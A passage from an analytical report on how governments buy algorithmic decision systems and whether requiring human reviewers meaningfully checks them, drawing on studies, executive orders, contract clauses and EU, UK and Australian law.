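In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees gave each bid between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three finalists. Standard scoring like this helps prevent corruption, but it can reward confident answers. Suppose one vendor writes that its product is free of bias and gets 14 points for fairness from each evaluator. Another reports that its product wrongly flags 12% of one group and 9% of another, and gets 10 from each. With ten evaluators, the second vendor finishes 40 points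 behind on fairness, even though its competitor may never have tested its product.

Many purchases skip the tender. City employees can often buy a cheap tool with a purchasing card, accept a free one, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. Cities set price thresholds to focus scrutiny on the riskiest purchases, but even a free chatbot can give thousands of residents wrong information. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through these routes. Their interviews show that the routes matter, but a sample of 19 people recruited through personal contacts is not enough to establish what share of purchases use them.

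### Policy choices inside the software

When a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons. Contracts are exempt from this procedure, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge one. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Mulligan and Bamberger argue that agencies therefore adopt policy choices without proper scrutiny when they buy software that learns from data. They blame a "procurement mindset", in which officials treat this software as equipment for a job whose aims are already settled.

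Mulligan and Bamberger identify five design choices that can set policy: what the system optimises, which outcome it predicts, what kind of model it uses, which data it learns from and how staff work with it. One of their examples is a system the US Department of Agriculture used to look for food stamp fraud. In 2002 the department barred several grocery shops serving Muslim East African communities from the programme because the system had flagged their sales as suspicious. Customers had made large purchases minutes apart, often for whole-dollar amounts.

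These purchases had innocent explanations. Women in these communities often shopped in groups of two or three. Many families had no car, so they bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat for as much as $150, and they ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. The system's designers had assumed fraud looks the same in every community. If the department had proposed a rule treating such purchases as suspicious, shopkeepers could have objected before it took effect.

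The choice of problem comes even earlier. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) reviews research on how public bodies, especially American local governments, define problems and acquire algorithms. When budgets are tight, tools that promise to do more with less are attractive, and officials who make highly visible decisions may welcome help in making them objectively. But officials also tend to reduce a large problem, such as homelessness, to a part they can measure.

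In Santa Clara County, California, a tool predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the following year, so the county can give them priority for permanent housing. Its creators called it "a fair, objective tool for triage". Suppose one person will cost $50,000 next year and little after that, while a younger person will cost $10,000 next year but $300,000 over the next two decades. A perfectly accurate tool would put the first person ahead. An accuracy test can't show whether that is right, because the answer depends on what the housing is for. High costs may well indicate great need, but Levy and colleagues point out that women, immigrants and minorities may cost less for reasons unrelated to need.

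Some software is internal equipment, such as a system that protects an agency's network, and requiring public consultation on every purchase would waste time. Mulligan and Bamberger's argument applies best to systems that affect people's rights or limit what officials can decide. Even for those systems, consultation does not guarantee success. In 2017 Boston's public schools offered $15,000 for an algorithm to redesign bus routes and school starting times. The district stated its aims openly, including a fairer distribution of starting times, and the winning team met them. But the changes were so disruptive that families protested and the district partly abandoned the plan. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman, cited by Levy and colleagues, explains that the district had asked people what they wanted in general but had given them no chance to examine or adjust the algorithm's trade-offs.

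### What buyers ask for

The cities' usual software reviews covered security, ease of use and set-up, and compatibility with existing systems. According to Johnson and colleagues, reviewers did not typically ask whether a product worked, whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, or whether its training data resembled the city's own. The common criteria also left out the cost of handling appeals. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

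Asking for error rates helps only if someone can interpret them. A privacy specialist said her department requested a statistical measure of accuracy from vendors but did not know what value was good enough. Vendors also ran tests on their own private datasets, so buyers could not easily compare products.

The interviews do not show how often cities required validation or error rates, but an earlier study by Robert Brauneis and Goodman, which Mulligan and Bamberger describe, gives some related figures. Brauneis and Goodman requested public records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would measure success. Without such a record, an agency cannot tell at renewal whether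 the product has worked as intended.

### Contract terms that make checking harder

Vendors often cite trade secrecy when they refuse to explain a product, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. Three of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed said vendors had refused to provide accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. Without those figures or the data behind them, a city can't tell whether a product's false positive rate is higher for one group than another.

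Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use paywalled products. If the contract includes no trial period or right to withdraw, a test may come too late to affect the purchase. After a system had caused harm, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Vendors sometimes added AI features to software that a city already depended on, so the city never had a chance to evaluate those features through a purchasing process.

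Many vendors provided no performance evaluations after launch. One city had to invent its own measures to check whether its gunshot detection system still worked. Four of the 19 employees described evaluating products themselves, while seven thought the vendor should. A vendor knows its product best, but it has little reason to report results that might lose it the contract. The buyer may also lack the data for an independent check. Levy and colleagues quote Mulligan's concern that Oakland, California, which uses a gunshot detection service, receives reports while the company keeps the raw data.

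Payment terms can also discourage checking. Suppose a vendor receives 10% of the benefit overpayments its system recovers, and the system issues 1,000 demands for $2,000 each, of which 300 are wrong. If everyone pays, the vendor earns $200,000. If staff catch the errors first, it earns $140,000, so case review costs it $60,000. Taking back the $200 fee after each successful appeal would not remove this incentive, because many people never appeal. If only one in ten of the wrongly accused appeals and wins, the vendor would have to forfeit more than $2,000 per successful appeal for wrong demands to become unprofitable. It is unclear how common such terms are in contracts for decision systems.

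### The US neutrality requirement for language models

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that made neutrality a condition of purchase. The order covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan, so developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

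The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructed them to request at least four things from vendors:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users, such as tutorials
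- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

A vendor can supply all four without testing its model for political bias. Agencies may request more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests, which might compare how a model answers paired prompts on political topics. They should also write the requirements into contracts as conditions of payment, so they can dismiss a vendor that refuses to correct a violation.

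Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that this lets vendors evaluate themselves. An April 2025 memo on buying AI required independent evaluation, but the December memo does not mention it. The requirement may still apply, since the December memo adds to the April one. Hickok's criticism of how existing contracts are treated is harder to answer, because agencies have to change those only "to the extent practicable" or before extending them, and most of the leading developers already had contracts.

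The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, struggled to turn the principles into enforceable terms. An early draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure their systems complied. The June 2026 draft dropped that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version, which took effect on 19 October, requires only "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, said the changes reflected how "unworkable" the original requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

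The final clause nevertheless gives the government more power to check vendors than many of the cities had. Officials may run automated assessments of a model and suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors have seven days to report changes that materially increase bias or make answers less truthful. But officials may also assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause leaves vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that they could use this to reject vendors whose content they dislike.

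In this case, a demand for neutrality has increased the buyer's formal oversight of the vendor. There is no evidence so far that it has changed the amount of human review in individual cases. Vought mentions human accountability in one general sentence but does not tell agencies to add or remove reviewers. An agency could still mistake compliance for a guarantee that a model is reliable in other ways. A model that treats both political parties' arguments alike may still misread a payslip or treat a postcode as a sign of fraud, and testing it with paired political prompts would not reveal either fault.

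### Contracts that strengthen oversight

Procurement can also prevent harm, because a buyer can refuse a system before it affects anyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector". Johnson and colleagues' study describes one city whose policy required an AI review. When a vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, the official in charge refused to buy. In another city, a drone company was open about its product's limits, which helped officials avoid using it where it was inaccurate.

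The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, has written standard contract terms for buying AI systems. Its Vendor Agreement requires a company to plan for AI incidents, correct them when they happen, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. Vendors use a separate fact sheet to describe what data they used for training, how they tested the system and what they did to make it fair. A city that includes both documents in its tender and contract can demand evidence before it buys and check the product afterwards.

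But most of the cities planned to adopt only parts of the coalition's documents. The terms also don't cover tools that employees buy with purchasing cards, because the city accepts the vendor's terms in those purchases. Three cities had set up separate AI reviews that could cover such tools. Some cities, though, gave reviewers no power to stop a purchase and went ahead with products that failed to meet their standards.

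A legal duty to assess automated systems could help public buyers with little bargaining power. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) proposes compulsory impact assessments in the United Kingdom, where the government has used at least 55 automated systems. Officials would have to complete an assessment while designing a system or before buying it. A vendor can refuse to answer one city's questions and lose only that city's business, but refusing would be much harder if every public body had to ask them.

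## Whether requiring a human reviewer restores the check

Many governments let agencies use algorithms for serious decisions on condition that a person stays involved. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 such policies from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. They take three approaches:

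- Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes "solely" on its own.
- Fourteen stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input, generally from someone who can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and considers other information as well.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of an individual decision, which excludes outside audits and approval before use. He argues that this kind of oversight rarely works, and that requiring it can make things worse.

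### Why Green distrusts these rules

The first part of the argument is that people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, including those in Kentucky and Virginia, often depart from risk scores, but their departures have tended to favour white defendants. In some studies, explaining an algorithm's reasoning to its users made them trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

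Human review is difficult partly because judging whether someone else's forecast is sound can be harder than making one. Agencies also often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

The second part is that an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to fix or abandon, because everyone assumes that the reviewer will catch errors. Green's main example is the *Loomis* ruling, in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had doubts about COMPAS but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and courts have no reason to use a score that may not change any.

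The reviewer may also take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Claims that an algorithm is objective and claims that humans control it can support each other. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what assistance to offer job seekers, and praised its objectivity and precision. When people raised concerns, the service described the result as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Green thinks such statements let officials take credit for the algorithm and avoid responsibility for its errors. The promise of case review helped protect the Austrian algorithm from closer scrutiny, whereas officials in Australia used trust in data to justify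 removing case review.

### What an agency would have to show first

Green does not want agencies to remove reviewers and let algorithms run alone. He proposes that an agency justify a system in writing, with evidence, before adopting it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust:

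| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

An algorithm counts as trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at its task, and if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The standard rises with the harm a mistake could do. Under this scheme, software could have calculated Australian welfare debts from verified fortnightly pay, because that is arithmetic. Robodebt's estimates of fortnightly pay from a yearly total would have failed the accuracy test.

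If the plan includes a reviewer, the agency must also test the reviewer and the algorithm together. Researchers would start with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then study the practitioners who will use the algorithm. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the combination improved decisions. It would then have to keep monitoring those decisions, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

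The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

### When even a poor reviewer helps

The best objection to Green's argument is that much of his evidence concerns algorithms that predict better than people do. Several of the worst public systems were nowhere near that good. Suppose an algorithm gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer overturns a share *c* of the wrong decisions and a share *w* of the right ones. The share that are wrong after the review is

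*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

so review reduces errors only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If the algorithm is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Few people could manage that. But Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed 93% of the fraud findings that its computer had made alone. If all of those were wrong, a reviewer who tossed a coin would have cut the errors from 930 to 500 in every 1,000 findings. (This counts a missed fraud as being just as bad as a false accusation. Giving more weight to false accusations would make the reviewer look better still.)

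Michigan should never have switched the system on, as Green could point out, but the state did not know in advance how bad the system would be. A reviewer is partly a safeguard in case the earlier checks fail, and Green's proposal depends heavily on those checks.

Written justifications and public approval can fail in the same ways as the checks in earlier cases. The Australian officials who designed Robodebt removed the mention of income averaging from their budget proposal, so the ministers who approved it had little chance to object. Amsterdam's fraud model passed reviews by a consultancy and the city's data protection officer, and the city went ahead although welfare recipients had asked it to stop. A written justification is only as reliable as the information in it, and public approval may mean little if few people read the justification. Green acknowledges that getting the public properly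 involved remains "an open challenge".

Another objection is that reviewers do different jobs. In much of the research, people second-guess a forecast using roughly the same facts as the algorithm. Such studies provide little evidence about reviewers who establish facts, such as the Australian compliance officers who obtained pay records. Even for forecasts, the findings are mixed. Green cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

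### Experiments with biased advice

Early research on automation bias focused on fields such as aviation and medicine, where automated aids had long been in use. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for the bias in public-sector decisions in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. They gave participants a prediction that other evidence contradicted, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

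The 904 participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whatever its source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

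The European Commission's Joint Research Centre then ran a larger test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition problems and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

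About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

This warning did not make them less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

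Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. When it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Both findings can be true if a reviewer can ignore most of an algorithm's recommendations and still absorb some of its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues also say that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But those preferences influenced choices just as much when there was no AI, so the fair AI neither reduced nor increased their personal bias.

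In an American experiment, people followed the advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. According to the University of Washington (2025), the candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the simulated AI recommendations had different levels of racial bias. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. HR Dive reported that when the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

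Suppose the biased AI always recommends the white candidate. People who would have chosen him 50% of the time without the AI now choose him 90% of the time, so human review removes only 10 of the 50 percentage points of bias that the AI would add on its own.

Distrust of the AI gave limited protection against its bias. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that participants who rated the AI as poor or unimportant still shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. The headline calls the participants recruiters, but the university describes them only as people. Bias fell by 13% among participants who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious bias.

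The study's design may explain why the participants deferred so much. The candidates were equally qualified, so no single recommendation looked wrong, and the bias was visible only across many choices. A person reviewing one file at a time would struggle to notice it, but an auditor with all the results could find it easily.

### Recruiters in Denmark and police in Spain

A study of real recruitment is more favourable to human review. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could check the list or skip it, then search the database and decide whom to contact. Names, photos and gender were hidden.

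The study divides women's chance of being chosen by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.85 for those who checked it and then did their own search.

The rise from 0.70 to at least 0.81 is good evidence that recruiters reduced the AI's imbalance. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is less certain because recruiters chose when to check the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The AI's own recommendations were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters checked them, which suggests that those vacancies already differed from the others. Kaya works for Jobindex. The ratio measures balance between men and women, not whether recruiters found the best candidates, and Jobindex does not know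 who was hired.

Spain's VioGén system is a harsher test of human review, because a mistake can leave someone in danger. When a woman reports abuse by a partner or former partner, police answer a standard set of questions and the software calculates her risk of further violence. The result guides how much protection she gets. Officers could raise a risk level they thought was too low, but a 2022 outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish nonprofit, reported that they kept the software's result in about 95% of cases.

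Officers who rarely override the software may be showing automation bias, but good officers would also rarely override it if it were usually right. Suppose it underestimates the danger to 50 women out of 1,000. Officers who raise 50 scores might pick exactly those women, or they might pick at random and help two or three of them. The override rate is 5% either way. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. That is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but a target for overrides would only encourage reviewers to make arbitrary changes. Regulators need to know what happened in the cases that officers changed and in those they left alone.

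### What reviewers need

Reviewers need evidence that did not come from the algorithm. Danish recruiters could search for candidates the AI had missed, and the candidates they found this way after checking the AI's list had the best gender ratio of all, 0.88. The American participants had little besides the recommendation to help them choose between equally good résumés. In Michigan, staff who reviewed fraud cases often had to accept the same averaged wages as the computer, and the agency later reversed almost half of their findings too. Making reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's answer can also help, according to experiments that Green cites.

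A reviewer who must clear 100 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each, which isn't enough time to obtain evidence such as a payslip. At Jobindex, the gender ratio rose from 0.73 among candidates whom recruiters only saw to 0.78 among those they clicked on and 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think the ratio rose because recruiters examined the later groups more carefully. Their explanation fits the figures, but they did not vary how much time recruiters had.

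A reviewer who finds a mistake must be able to correct it. In Australia, an automated tool made the final decision on support packages for older people for much of a year, and staff could not change a result they believed was wrong. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the government allowed corrections only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and then only if the result was "clearly incorrect". Even reviewers with formal authority to correct a mistake may not use it. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they represented their employer's interests and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

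The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Without this feedback, reviewers cannot tell good overrides from bad ones. In the COMPAS experiment described earlier, people predicted rare violent rearrests much better when they learned the outcome after each case. They worked without an algorithm, but someone checking an algorithm's forecasts faces a similar problem. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

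Feedback is easier to provide for some decisions than for others. Jobindex hears from more than a quarter of the people its recruiters contact. A welfare agency that wrongly rejects a claim may never hear about the mistake if the claimant gives up. The agency would have to reopen a random sample of closed cases to find its reviewers' mistakes.

### What the law requires

Few laws guarantee all of these conditions. The main rules differ in whether they require a person at all, a competent one, or only a chance to ask for one:

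| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | A person, with exceptions that leave a right to ask for one | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Competent supervision of high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | For most decisions, a right to ask for a person | Passed in 2025 |
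| Australian government framework | Not yet settled | In development |
| Kate Chaney's bill in Australia | The ability to overrule high-risk decisions, and a right to review | Before Parliament |

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Official guidance says that a reviewer's involvement must be more than token, but the article sets no standard for the reviewer's competence.

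An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a score. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The test is how much the score influences the outcome in practice. New York City's hiring law also uses a test of influence, but exempts a tool that carries no more weight than any other criterion.

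The AI Act requires more of human reviewers. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and welfare, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules do not generally require someone to examine every case.

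It is also hard to say what a competent overseer should conclude. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Someone overseeing a hiring system must therefore apply discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and cannot simply adopt the developer's statistical definition of fairness. If there is no agreed right answer, a regulator will struggle to prove that automation bias led the overseer to a wrong decision.

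The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

The UK, by contrast, has loosened its limits on solely automated decisions. Its earlier law allowed those with serious effects only on the three grounds in Article 22. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, an opinion article published before the bill passed, explains that the new rules permit them as long as people can make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The law firm Burges Salmon advises businesses that emerging best practice is for reviewers to understand a model's limits and biases.

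A right to request human review helps only the people who use it. Australia's Department of Human Services told people about their right to a Robodebt review, and fewer than 1% of them asked for one. An organisation that switches from required review to review on request therefore avoids most of its reviews, even if it handles every request carefully. A review may also come too late to prevent the harm.

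Australia still has no general rule on human review of automated government decisions, although the Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework in 2023. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*). Pollock (2026) reported in July, in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, but this requirement does not provide for human review.

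Meanwhile, a government bill debated in June 2026 would let software decide what support people receive from the National Disability Insurance Scheme, even where the decision involves discretion. In an article for UTS (2026), a Sydney university, the former human rights commissioner Edward Santow and his colleague Sarah Sacher objected that the bill would also remove the usual internal review by a more senior officer. The head of the agency could step in instead, but would not have to. Santow and Sacher did not object to automating simple calculations. The government had spoken of "low-value, routine claims", but the bill's wording went much further.

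Guidance from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) says that Senate committees examining such bills will ask whether an automated system would make discretionary decisions, and whether it might apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual judgement. The committees can raise objections, but their scrutiny does not guarantee a human reviewer for the people affected.

Kate Chaney, the independent MP who had called for regulation in March, introduced her own bill on 7 September. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she promises that people will supervise high-risk decisions and be able to overrule them, and that anyone affected will have "a fast, genuine right to review". OPAX, a site that tracks Parliament, adds in its summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), that the bill would generally prohibit automating discretionary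 judgements, require risk assessments beforehand and create a public register of systems. The bill was still before Parliament in late November.

The bill comes closer to Green's proposal than the other rules do, because it combines checks on individual decisions with checks on the system. But an official can have the power to overrule a computer without having to examine its decisions, and so might never open a file. The bill would also let the Ombudsman audit automated systems, which could show how often officials overrule the computer and whether they are right when they do.
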